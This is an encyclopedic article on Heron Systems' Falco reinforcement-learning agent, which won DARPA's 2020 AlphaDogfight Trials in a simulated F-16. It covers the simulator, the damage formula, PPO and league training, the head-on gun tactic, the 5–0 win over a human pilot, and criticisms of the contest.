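# Heron Systems' AlphaDogfight agent: its training, its tactics and its path into Shield AI's Hivemind

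## The company, the contest and the simulated dogfight

Falco is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent, a program that observes a situation and acts on it without human help. Heron Systems, a small US defence contractor, built it to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close-range combat. In August 2020 Falco won the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's agency for speculative research, and then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none. The following July Shield AI (2021), a company that makes software for flying uncrewed aircraft, announced that it had bought Heron.

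### Heron Systems before the Trials

Heron was founded in 1993 and had offices in Alexandria, Virginia, and in California, a town in southern Maryland. Defense Daily's *Heron Systems Wins Crown in DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* places it near the Navy's Patuxent air station, which fits its earlier business. According to a small-business profile, *Heron Systems Inc*, the firm worked for the Navy and the Air Force and sold tools for laboratory testing and simulation, including processors that let simulation software handle different communication protocols without reprogramming.

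In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* after the win, Heron's vice-president, Brett Darcey, said the company had about 30 staff. He said it developed autonomy software for robotic systems, built around agents, and tested airborne equipment such as radios and radars. Heron had also done a small job for Skyborg, an Air Force programme on autonomous aircraft, though Darcey hesitated to call that AI. For Gamebreaker, another DARPA programme, it was using the strategy game StarCraft II to study how to tip a balanced contest decisively towards one side. Darcey said the company had had no public profile. The team took the name Falco from a character in the Star Fox video games, whom they remembered as a fairly dependable wingman.

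### Why DARPA wanted a contest

The Trials prepared the ground for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which focused on pilots' trust in automation. DARPA wanted pilots to leave the split-second flying of a close fight to software so that they could concentrate on the wider battle and eventually direct several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. In *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), DARPA acknowledged that dogfights should be rare in future wars. It chose them because new fighter pilots learn to dogfight as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, and earn confidence by doing it. Dogfights were also practical to use because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do.

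In *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021), Javorsek, ACE's programme manager, set out a plan to begin in simulation, move to small drones and finish on full-size combat aircraft. The programme reached that final stage, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes AI software flying a real F-16 against one with a human pilot.

The contest came first, cost much less and took place entirely in simulation. DARPA said in a notice to developers, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) AlphaDogfight Trials* (2019), that it hoped to reach people who did not normally work for the Defense Department and to learn which kinds of algorithm suited the problem. It recruited them through a research consortium that charged firms of any size $500 a year for membership. There was no prize money. Firms could apply to ACE without entering the contest, and entering did not guarantee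 them a place.

Accounts differ on whether the Trials were part of ACE. DARPA (2019) called them related but not formally part of the programme, whereas the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the contest for DARPA, later described them as part of it. The difference is mostly administrative. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account by APL staff, treats the contest as a way of reducing risk before ACE. The organisers wanted to know whether an algorithm could learn close-range air combat at all, and whether a competition would attract unusual companies and speed up the work.

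### Eight teams and a moving date

DARPA chose eight teams. Heron's seven rivals were Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences, SoarTech, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, PhysicsAI, Perspecta Labs and EpiSci (also listed as EpiSys Science). The eight included a four-person firm as well as Lockheed Martin, one of the world's largest arms manufacturers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the Lockheed Martin entry, reports that the submissions ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned everything from data.

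After a kickoff on 30 September 2019, the teams met at APL in Laurel, Maryland, for Trial 1 on 19–21 November and Trial 2 on 28–30 January 2020, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020). A later DARPA release, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), puts Trial 1 in October, which looks like a mistake, since APL and DARPA's other announcements give November. Between the two trials, the organisers replaced the simulated F-15 with an F-16, partly to match ACE.

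In both trials the teams fought only opponents that APL had written. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. "BUD FSM" chose scripted responses according to the state of the fight. The most advanced, "AlphaMav0", had learned by fighting copies of itself. APL gave the teams agents like these in advance to train against. Under DARPA's original plan, the opponents would have limited engine power, limited turning force and a restricted set of manoeuvres in Trial 1, only the power limit in Trial 2, and no limits in the finals.

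DARPA first scheduled the finals for March 2020 in Nevada, and then for April. The pandemic delayed them until August and eventually moved them online. To fill the gap, APL added a virtual scrimmage on 18 May, in which the teams' agents fought one another in a round robin, and another followed in July. Darcey recalled to Overt Defense that Heron had been well ahead in April but that the other eventual semi-finalists then caught up, and he was not sure Heron would have won in June or July. The extra months also gave Heron time to try more ideas, and he judged its August agent far more capable than the one it would have entered in April.

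The finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020, with APL broadcasting from Laurel. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020) gives the format:

- On 18 August each team's agent fought five agents developed by APL.
- On 19 August the teams fought one another in a round robin. Each pairing met up to 20 times, from starting positions that ranged from favourable to unfavourable.
- On 20 August the top four entered a knockout. Each match had 20 fights, and neither aircraft started with an advantage. The champion then faced the human pilot in five fights.

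### What happens in a dogfight

A dogfight is combat between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. A fighter's gun is fixed facing forward, so the pilot aims it by pointing the whole aeroplane. The space behind an enemy is therefore valuable, because an attacker there can shoot at an opponent who cannot shoot back. Turning hard brings the nose round quickly but slows the aircraft, and an aircraft that has lost too much speed can no longer turn well. Diving regains some of the speed but loses height.

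Basic fighter manoeuvres are the standard turns and positions pilots use to manage these trades and try to get behind an opponent. They aim for the "control zone", a rough cone stretching back from the other aircraft's tail. Pope and colleagues put it at about 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees at 4,000. An attacker who holds that position can counter whatever the defender tries.

The merge is the moment when two aircraft flying towards each other meet and pass. If both come through it unharmed, each must turn back towards the other, and their choices of direction, speed and height strongly affect who ends up behind whom. Passing is dangerous. *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering, T-45 Strike* (2016), a textbook for student pilots from the US Navy's air training command (CNATRA), requires at least 500 feet between aircraft at all times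 and has pilots announce how they will pass, for instance left side to left side.

The Navy is less ready than DARPA to treat dogfighting as obsolete. The textbook says that long-range missiles have become accurate and reliable, but that jamming, rules of engagement or a mistake with the switches could still bring a pilot close to an enemy. It also describes the manoeuvres as useful practice in handling an aircraft and making quick decisions, even if the pilot never uses them in war.

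### Agent, policy and reward

Heron, Lockheed Martin and APL all used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each moment the agent receives a description of its situation and uses a rule, called its policy, to choose an action. In this case the policy is a neural network. The simulation then returns the new situation and a reward, a number that is higher when the agent is doing well. Over a very large number of fights, training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

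Someone has to decide what earns reward, and the agent will pursue whatever that is without needing to be told which manoeuvre to fly. The method needs far more practice than any pilot could get in the air, and the Trials suited it because DeMay and colleagues had built a simulation that ran much faster than real time.

### The simulator

APL built its simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls and to the air. The model has six degrees of freedom, so the aircraft can move along three axes and rotate about all three. Many earlier studies of learned air combat had used cruder physics or let the agent choose from ready-made manoeuvres, but in APL's simulator the agent had to control the aircraft directly.

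According to Pope and colleagues, an agent controlled the ailerons, which roll the aircraft; the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down; the rudder, which swings the nose sideways; and the throttle. These were continuous settings that passed through the F-16's flight control system. The simulator exchanged data with the agents 50 times per simulated second, but a team could let its agent decide less often, and an early Lockheed Martin policy acted ten times a second.

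The agent received its own position, speed, acceleration, attitude (which way the aircraft points and how far it is banked), fuel, thrust and remaining health, among other data. It also received the opponent's position, speed, attitude and health. The data contained no sensor noise. An agent never had to search for the other aircraft, never lost sight of it behind its own wing and never misjudged its distance. DeMay and colleagues, who had reason to present the contest favourably, list this perfect state information among its unrealistic features.

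Even with exact data, the fights were not perfectly repeatable. The Lockheed Martin team found that the same neural network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. These differences compounded 50 times a second and could turn a win into a loss. To address this, the team cut off the extra decimal places during training.

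A fight lasted at most 300 simulated seconds. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet, which stood in for the ground. If time ran out with both aircraft still flying, the fight was a draw. The only weapon was a gun, which the simulator modeled by checking whether one aircraft was inside a particular region in front of the other, without tracking bullets.

### The weapon engagement zone

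That region was the weapon engagement zone: a cone extending from the aircraft's nose, with an aperture of 2 degrees, that counted only between 500 and 3,000 feet. The 2 degrees appear to be the full width of the cone, one degree either side of the nose, because the reward that Pope and colleagues designed for good aim switches on at one degree. As long as the opponent was inside the zone it lost health at a rate that depended on d, the distance between the two aircraft in feet:

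damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

At 1,000 feet this gives 2000/2500, or 0.8 per second, and at 2,500 feet it gives 500/2500, or 0.2 per second. If full health counts as 1, removing all of it takes 1.25 seconds of steady aim at 1,000 feet and 5 seconds at 2,500 feet. At distance d, the cone is 2 × d × tan 1° wide.

| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Width of the cone (feet) |
|---|---|---|
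| 500 | 1.0 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 35 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 87 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 105 |

Getting close therefore brought a large advantage but required more precise flying. At 500 feet, the centre of the other aircraft had to be within about 9 feet of the line of aim, and two aircraft flying at high speed do not stay 500 feet apart for long.

The formula depends only on distance, so a second of accurate aim from straight ahead did as much damage as a second from behind, and two aircraft approaching nose to nose could be inside each other's zones at once. Navy training is far more restrictive. CNATRA counts one second of accurate tracking as a kill, similar to the simulator's rate at close range, but it forbids students to make gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the target's nose and tells them to break off every gun attack at 1,000 feet. The simulator's damage rates were highest inside that distance.

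Such a narrow target also made learning difficult. The simulator rewarded only damage, and an untrained agent, moving its controls more or less at random, will almost never hold an opponent within one degree of its nose. It may fly many fights without any signal that one action was better than another. Designers can start the agent on easier tasks or use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress, such as turning towards the opponent. The Lockheed Martin team relied heavily on shaping. APL's own developers were warier of it. DeMay and colleagues caution that such rewards often encourage unintended behaviour, and that they prescribe part of the solution in advance.

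## How Falco was trained, and what "four billion" counts

Heron, too, rewarded its agent for progress towards a shot, though Darcey called the scheme relatively simple. Behr reported in *AI Pilot Defeats Human in DARPA Fighter Combat Simulation* that Heron would publish some details of its training later in 2020, but the company seems never to have published a technical account of Falco. Most of the available detail comes from interviews with Darcey and with Ben Bell, the senior machine learning engineer who co-led the project, and from a YouTube question-and-answer session that Heron held after its win. No transcript of the session appears to be public, so only the remarks that reporters published remain.

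### From soft actor-critic to PPO

In *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), Bell recalled that Heron's agents still flew poorly a week before Trial 1, in November 2019. Darcey told Overt Defense that the team worked on handling before tactics. He compared an agent with good tactics but poor control to a basketball player who knows he should drive to the basket but isn't athletic enough to get there.

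Heron began with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the controls. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each choice, and the actor learns to prefer choices that the critic rates highly. The word "soft" refers to a bonus for variety. At each step SAC tries to maximise

reward + α × entropy

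where entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives when it has no strong reason to prefer one action. SAC also stores past experience and learns from it many times over, which saves simulation time.

Heron's SAC agents improved, then plateaued. After many experiments, the team blamed the algorithm and replaced it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Darcey said the switch was "probably" in February or March 2020, which would be after Trial 2. Heron then more or less restarted the training, using what the team had learned so far.

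Darcey said the results confirmed the team's diagnosis, but the evidence for that is weak. The second round of training also benefited from everything Heron had learned in the first, and the company released no comparison of the two algorithms. Lockheed Martin used SAC throughout and finished second. Darcey also described Heron as stuck on a plateau again after the switch to PPO, during the months of delay before the finals.

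### One PPO update

PPO learns from fights that the current policy, or one very close to it, has just flown, and then discards them. That uses more simulation than SAC, but the training data always match what the agent now does. The algorithm's main idea is a limit on how much the agent can gain by changing its behaviour in response to one batch of fights. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), with this objective:

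L = average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A is the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. Schulman and colleagues got good results with ε = 0.2, but Heron has not disclosed its setting.

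Suppose the old policy pulled hard on the stick in some situation with probability 0.10, and this turned out well, with an advantage of +2. Training then raises the probability. At 0.12, ρ is 1.2 and the objective is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. At 0.15, ρ is 1.5 and ρA is 3.0, but the clipped term is still 2.4, and the objective takes the smaller value. Raising the probability beyond 0.12 therefore doesn't increase the objective, so one lucky fight cannot make the agent pull hard every time. The next batch starts from 0.12 and allows a rise to 0.144. If pulling hard keeps turning out well, ten such updates can raise the probability from 0.10 to about 0.62.

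The minimum matters when an action turns out badly. If the advantage is −2 and the probability has nevertheless risen to 0.15, ρA is −3.0 and the clipped term is −2.4. The formula takes −3.0, so the full penalty still pushes the probability back down. (With continuous controls like Falco's, the ratio usually compares probability densities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

### The reward

Heron never published the reward formula, but Darcey said it was based on the track angle and the distance to the target, with "some other things" built on them. The track angle is the angle between the aircraft's nose and its opponent, so it is zero when the agent points straight at the other aircraft.

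Lockheed Martin did publish a reward formula for track angle, which shows how such a reward can work. In two of the company's policies, Pope and colleagues penalized the agent by (θ/180)^(4/9) at every step, where θ is the track angle in degrees. The penalty is 0.73 at 90 degrees, 0.28 at 10 degrees and 0.10 at 1 degree. On average, each degree of improvement reduces the penalty about five times as much between 10 and 0 degrees as between 90 and 10. The agent therefore has more incentive to keep turning as it nears a firing position.

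Bell said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that Falco gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk, so it would accept a 51% chance of a kill. If a kill counts as +1 and a loss as −1, that chance is worth 0.51 − 0.49 = +0.02, barely better than declining. If a loss counted double, the same gamble would be worth −0.47, and the agent would need more than a two-in-three chance of a kill to accept. Bell said Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety.

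Heron used a simple reward but also drew on human expertise. Janes reported that the company replayed Falco's flights in an analysis tool called TacView and reviewed them with a subcontractor, BGI LLC, to find weaknesses. Darcey said two virtual reality cockpits also helped with training but did not explain how.

### Why Heron used a league

Darcey described the training as a competitive league much like the one used to train AlphaStar, the Google DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. A league addresses a weakness of ordinary self-play.

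In the simplest kind of self-play, an agent trains against its own latest copy. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Training against rock teaches it to play paper, training against paper teaches it scissors, and training against scissors teaches it rock again. The agent has beaten its predecessor three times and is back where it started. The same can happen in a dogfight if one tactic beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first.

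Keeping the old versions as opponents stops this cycle. For example, a pool of ten players might have five who play rock, three who play paper and two who play scissors. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, rock averages −0.1 against this pool, paper +0.3 and scissors −0.2, so a new agent learns paper. As more paper players join, scissors becomes the better choice, and over time the pool moves towards an even mix, against which no single choice has an edge.

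APL trained its own agents in roughly this way. DeMay and colleagues describe software that drew opponents from a store of past versions, favouring the more skilled ones, and added a new agent to the store once it won often enough. But all the opponents were earlier versions of the same agent, so they could share its blind spots.

Besides its main agents, AlphaStar's league had "exploiters", which DeepMind trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind also matched the main agents more often with opponents that beat them. DeepMind (2019) reported that the league ran automatically and started from agents trained by supervised learning on records of human games.

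Heron disclosed much less about its own version. According to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, the company trained over 100 agents that differed in their goals, neural networks and options for controlling the aircraft. The agents fought each other repeatedly so that none would specialise in beating one type of opponent. Darcey said Heron then picked the agents with high win rates. The head-on attack emerged from this process without anyone programming it.

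Heron has not said whether it trained exploiters, how it matched opponents or how often it added new agents. Its training probably started differently from DeepMind's, because Bell said the team used only reinforcement learning, which would rule out first training agents to copy human pilots. Win rate also measures skill only against the agents in the league. An agent could beat a hundred of them and still do badly against a style of flying that none of them had learned.

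### Ten decisions a second

Falco changed its controls about ten times per simulated second (10 hertz, or Hz), while Bell thought most rivals changed theirs at about 50 Hz, the simulator's full rate. The lower rate might seem to be a disadvantage in aiming, because an aircraft turning at 20 degrees per second swings its nose 2 degrees in a tenth of a second, which is the full width of the cone.

Bell argued the opposite in Aviation Today. He said slower control made the flying smoother and forced the agent to commit. When Falco lined up a shot, it could not rely on constant small corrections, so it had to choose a path that would keep the opponent inside the cone for about the next three seconds.

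Fewer decisions can also make learning easier in general. A 300-second fight contains 15,000 decisions at 50 Hz but only 3,000 at 10 Hz, so the agent has fewer actions to consider when it works out which one led to a hit. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards by a fixed factor at each step. With Lockheed Martin's factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Those 100 steps cover 2 seconds of flight at 50 Hz and 10 seconds at 10 Hz. Heron's factor is unknown, but with the same factor Falco would have looked five times as far ahead as an agent deciding at 50 Hz.

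Lockheed Martin's team replaced a 10 Hz policy in its agent with a 50 Hz version that also had an extra penalty for getting too close. Over 300 test fights, the agent's wins minus losses rose from 52 to 56. The change in rate made little difference there, but this is only a rough check because the penalty changed at the same time and the policy was one part of a larger agent.

### Lockheed Martin's two-level agent

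Darcey told Janes that Heron won because its agent learned everything from the controls to the tactics in a single process, while its rivals used hand-written expert systems or hybrid, layered designs. Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had a layered design, and Pope and colleagues published a detailed description of it.

At the lower level were three policies, each able to fly a whole fight alone:

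- The control zone policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its reward covered relative position, closing speed, hits given and received, height, and the risk of overshooting.
- The aggressive shooter took the shots that did most damage, even if they left it exposed.
- The conservative shooter valued a hit equally at any range, and so tried to hold a firing position.

The rewards for the two shooters did not depend on which side of the opponent they approached from, and both learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. To give them more practice at shooting, the team started their training fights with one aircraft already in the other's sights and multiplied both aircraft's health by ten.

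At the upper level of Lockheed Martin's agent, a fourth network chose ten times a second which of the three lower policies should fly. The team trained the lower policies first and then froze them, so that the selector did not have to learn about policies that were still changing. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched replays, and the team revised the rewards in response. The agent trained against about thirty other agents and copies of itself, and it met the harder opponents more often. Like Heron, Lockheed Martin used a varied pool of opponents, but it put much more human knowledge into the rewards.

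Measured by wins minus losses, successive versions of the whole agent improved from 52 to 134, the score of the version that entered the finals. A version whose selector's reward counted only hits given and received scored 91. The next two versions, with penalties for poor pointing and low flying, scored 119 and 126. This suggests that even a simple reward benefits from a term for pointing, though the team had also changed the starting positions.

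Heron beat Lockheed Martin in the final, but the two agents differed in algorithm, reward, control rate and structure, so these results cannot show which company had the better method.

### What "four billion" counts

Press reports differed on what the "four billion" in Falco's training counted. In *AI Fighter Jet Obliterates Human Air Force Pilot in Simulated Dogfight*, Tangermann reported more than four billion simulations, or about 12 years of flight time, citing what Bell told the news site Defense One. Behr also wrote of simulations. *AI Versus Ace*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead reported four billion dogfights, also equal to about 12 years.

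When Overt Defense asked about the "four billion steps", Darcey said they were units of time and that he thought each was 100 milliseconds long. That matches the 10 Hz control rate that Bell described. It also fits the twelve-year figure, because twelve years divided by four billion is just under a tenth of a second, which is far too short for a dogfight.

| What "four billion" might count | Length of each | Total simulated time |
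|---|---|---|
| Steps at 50 Hz | 0.02 seconds | 2.5 years |
| Steps at 10 Hz | 0.1 seconds | 12.7 years |
| Short fights | 30 seconds | 3,800 years |
| Fights that run to the time limit | 300 seconds | 38,000 years |

Four billion matches the reported 12 years only if it counts steps at 10 Hz. If a typical fight lasted 30 seconds, four billion steps would be about 13 million fights, still far more than the "thousands of simulations" in which the contestants practised, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020).

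Darcey gave a second figure in the same answer, saying that the agent Heron submitted had 31 years of flight training time. At 100 milliseconds per step, 31 years is about 9.8 billion steps, more than twice the four billion. Even counting the flight time of both aircraft, four billion steps come to only about 25 years. Perhaps the four billion steps belong to one training run and the 31 years also include the earlier agents from which Falco developed, but no published account reconciles the two figures. It is also unclear whether the four billion steps cover one agent or the whole league.

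Both totals count uninterrupted flying. Four billion steps come to about 111,000 hours in the air, so BestHub's *AI Fighter Falco Beats Human Pilot in Simulated Dogfight* is misleading when it compares them with the length of a pilot's career ("30 years of a human pilot's experience").

### Hardware, code and later work

Overt Defense's interviewer recalled from the YouTube session that the training took five weeks. If so, the simulations together ran at about 130 times real time and produced about 1,300 steps per second. Heron used its own servers, with Nvidia graphics cards that the interviewer called "GTX 6000s", probably Quadro RTX 6000s. Darcey did not say how many, but he presented them as proof that a small company could do such work without renting cloud computers. Lockheed Martin rented an Amazon machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards for one of its training runs, which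 took up to a month for a lower-level policy and up to a week for the selector. The bottleneck was the simulator's demand for ordinary processors, not the graphics cards.

Heron released some training code, a framework called adeptRL that it started in 2018. According to BestHub, Heron trained Falco with it. The project description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists two learning algorithms, A2C and IMPALA, and Atari games as the environment. It doesn't mention PPO, a league or a simulated F-16. Falco may have developed from this framework, but the description doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the agent.

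Recent research still uses much of Falco's training method. For *ACE*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano unconnected with DARPA's programme, Greco trained F-16 agents in JSBSim by self-play against frozen opponents, using a version of PPO with memory. One of the two agents came to dominate, landing an average of 15 shots per fight to the other's 1.7, and Greco proposes league training as a remedy. The reward had separate terms for position, distance, height, damage, time and several other factors.

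Lockheed Martin's layered approach has successors too. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several levels of control for teams of F-16s and A-4s in JSBSim, with a much larger gun zone, 8 degrees wide and 3.5 kilometres long. *AgilePE* (2026) applies self-play to drone pursuit and evasion.

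## The head-on gun attack and what the 5–0 win showed

On the last day of the Trials, Falco beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final, according to DeMay and colleagues. Only one of those 40 fights ended without a kill. In the other semi-final, which Lockheed Martin won 13–2 against PhysicsAI, five of the 20 fights ended without a kill. The Center for Public Integrity put Falco's total against other agents at 213 kills and 16 losses, a win rate of 93%.

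DARPA identified the human opponent only by his call sign, "Banger". He was a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, he lost all five fights in a total of about ten minutes. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Colin Price, who commanded a Navy F/A-18 squadron, counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger. That count probably explains why *AI’s Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) gives the score as 15–0.

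Falco won the first four fights with quick kills at the merge. Banger had watched the earlier matches and tried to dodge the head-on attacks, but Falco could turn in behind him more easily than a human pilot could, according to Pressman's *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (2020). The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reports that before the fifth fight, Banger said the standard techniques were not working and he would try something else.

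Banger then manoeuvred hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning, survived the early merges and took the fight down towards the 1,000-foot floor. Bell thought he was hoping Falco would fly into it. Heron's agents had done so in almost half their defensive situations in earlier trials, but the company had worked on the problem before the finals. The two aircraft circled near the floor at 9 G, nine times the force of gravity, until Falco won.

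Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0. Pope and colleagues don't name the pilot, who may have been Banger again. The agent took shots from head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes. Since two agents with different algorithms and structures won by the same score, Heron's particular method cannot fully explain the result. Either machine learning had become good at this task in general, or the conditions of the contest suited machines.

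### Where the tactic came from

Darcey told Overt Defense that he thought the head-on attack arose because the agents in the training league had become good at ordinary manoeuvring. Each could deny the others a steady shot, and more and more fights ended in draws. Some agents learned to win by opening with a head-on gun attack and setting up another if the first failed. Their win rates rose, and Heron picked its entry from among them.

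Selecting agents by win rate would favour head-on attackers even if they were no better overall. Suppose a careful agent wins 20% of its fights, loses 10% and draws the rest, while a head-on attacker wins 55% and loses 45%. Each agent's wins exceed its losses by 10 percentage points, but if a draw counts as a failure to win, the attacker looks far better, 55% to 20%. Heron has not said how it counted draws, so this is only one way Darcey's account could be right.

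Darcey said Falco could also fight conventionally. When Lockheed Martin's agent or Banger declined the head-on pass, he said, Falco got behind them and fired. Pope and colleagues, however, say Lockheed Martin's agent was usually shot down in the first nose-to-nose exchange of the final, but could generally gain and keep the better position when it survived. Both companies had an interest in their version. In both accounts, the opening exchange decided most of the fights.

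### What a head-on pass was worth

The simulator's scoring made that exchange very valuable. Damage per second rose in a straight line from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, whatever the direction of the attack. If two aircraft close at a constant v feet per second, and one keeps the other inside its weapon engagement zone the whole way, the total damage is:

damage = ∫ (3000 − d) / (2500 × v) dd, from d = 500 to d = 3000, = 1250 / v

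Multiplying the average damage rate, 0.5 per second, by the time spent in the zone, 2500/v seconds, gives the same answer. If each aircraft flies at about 460 miles per hour, they close at 1,350 feet per second, and the pass lasts 1.85 seconds and does 0.93 damage.

If full health is 1, one perfect pass therefore removes nearly all of it, and a perfect pass below 1,250 feet per second kills outright. Pope and colleagues never state the value of full health, so 1 is an assumption, and their evidence on it is mixed. They recall that Falco usually finished its fights with Lockheed Martin's agent with only a little health left, as it would after a near-perfect pass by both sides. But they also mention training fights that ended one step after the first hit. Damage of at most 1 per second could not destroy a healthy aircraft that quickly, although a crash could.

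Small differences in aim and nerve decided such an exchange. Bell told Aviation Week that both agents would be pointing at each other and doing damage, and that Falco won in the fractions of a second when its opponent's nose drifted off target. Pope and colleagues noticed another difference. Their agent scored 7% more hits than Falco in the final but from farther away, and it seemed to give up the attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass. Falco kept coming. The cost of stopping early follows from the same formula, again at 1,350 feet per second:

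| Distance at which the attacker stops aiming (feet) | Damage done | Opponent's remaining health |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 800 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

An agent that turned away at 800 feet gave up nearly a quarter of the damage available. Pope and colleagues suspect that it learned to do so in the training fights with ten times the normal health. In those fights, a perfect pass took off less than a tenth of the opponent's health, so it made sense to prepare for a longer fight. The team had also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, so the agent could not tell when one more hit would win.

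### The 51% gamble

Falco's readiness to take a 51% chance of a kill depended on how little extra weight it gave to its own survival. If a kill is worth +1, a loss costs w and declining is worth nothing, then a pass with probability p of a kill is worth:

p − w × (1 − p)

The agent should accept when p exceeds w/(1 + w). With w = 3, a 51% chance of a kill is worth 0.51 − 1.47 = −0.96, and the agent should wait until its chance is better than 75%. With w = 5 it needs more than 83%, so it would turn down an attack even at the 80% success rate that Falco achieved against Lockheed Martin.

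Equal weights suit a tournament, where a destroyed aircraft returns for the next fight. In a war, an aircraft with a 51% chance of surviving each fight would survive five fights only 3% of the time. Equal weights also make a collision that destroys both aircraft worth +1 − 1 = 0, the same as a draw.

With the 51%, Bell was probably describing the behaviour that the reward encouraged, not a number that Falco worked out in flight, because he said Heron's method did not predict either aircraft's future position. He told Sandboxx News that a more cautious setting might make pilots more comfortable, but that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective.

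### Training rules and the risk of collision

Pilots in training may not fight as Falco did. They must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not shoot from within 45 degrees of the target's nose, as the Navy's textbook states. Another Navy training manual, *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, prohibits head-on gun attacks and requires pilots always to assume that the other aircraft has not seen them. The simulator did not enforce these rules. Javorsek said that both aircraft, including Banger's, "routinely" broke the limits, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

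Holding the shot leads almost automatically to such near misses. Two aircraft 500 feet apart, still pointing at each other and closing at 1,350 feet per second, would meet in 0.37 seconds. Even an instant 9 G turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so two aircraft turning in opposite directions would pass about 40 feet apart. To pass 500 feet apart, both would have to start turning when they were about 1,770 feet from each other, and a perfect attack would have done only 0.22 of damage by then.

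The rules exist for safety in training, and an enemy would not follow them. But Banger pointed out that they also build habits. He said he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something or taking a head-on shot, and that the AI would exploit this. Price agreed that most pilots do not have the shot in their repertoire because they cannot practise it.

Some of the danger would remain in combat. A pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. The simulator had no debris, and Pope and colleagues do not list collision among the ways a fight could end.

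A real gun would also make the attack harder. Bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot must aim ahead of the target, while the simulator counted a hit as soon as the nose pointed at it. Price estimated that a human pilot in a head-on pass has about three seconds to track, judge and shoot while avoiding a collision, and he considered it a low-probability shot. He was impressed that Falco could use all of that time to refine its aim and none of it for self-preservation. The Trials showed that Falco could point an aircraft very precisely but did not test whether it could hit a target with bullets.

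### Objections to the match

Critics objected most often to the perfect state information. In *The Future of Air Warfare*, published by the American defence think tank CSBA, CSBA fellow Christopher Bassler noted that with exact data, a kill at close quarters depended only on reaction time, which favours a machine. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the opponent is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the other aircraft's bank that reveal its next move, whereas Falco received the bank angle as a number.

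APL had tried to even this out. DeMay and colleagues designed the display in Banger's virtual reality headset to match the information the agent received, and current and former pilots helped refine it. The display showed the distance to the other aircraft, the closing speed, the difference in height and an enlarged outline of the opponent. An icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and a red overlay flashed when Banger was taking damage. This answers the complaint that Falco had secret information, but Banger still had to read the display while flying, whereas Falco's network received exact values directly. Darcey conceded that the agent had a great advantage. He said Heron had always known this, and the point was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

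The headset and replica controls also put Banger at a disadvantage, as Bell himself said. Banger sat in a chair and could not feel the aircraft's movements, though Price's description of modern fighters suggests that this matters less than it once did. Their computer-controlled flight systems give little physical feedback, so pilots have to keep checking their instruments for speed and G.

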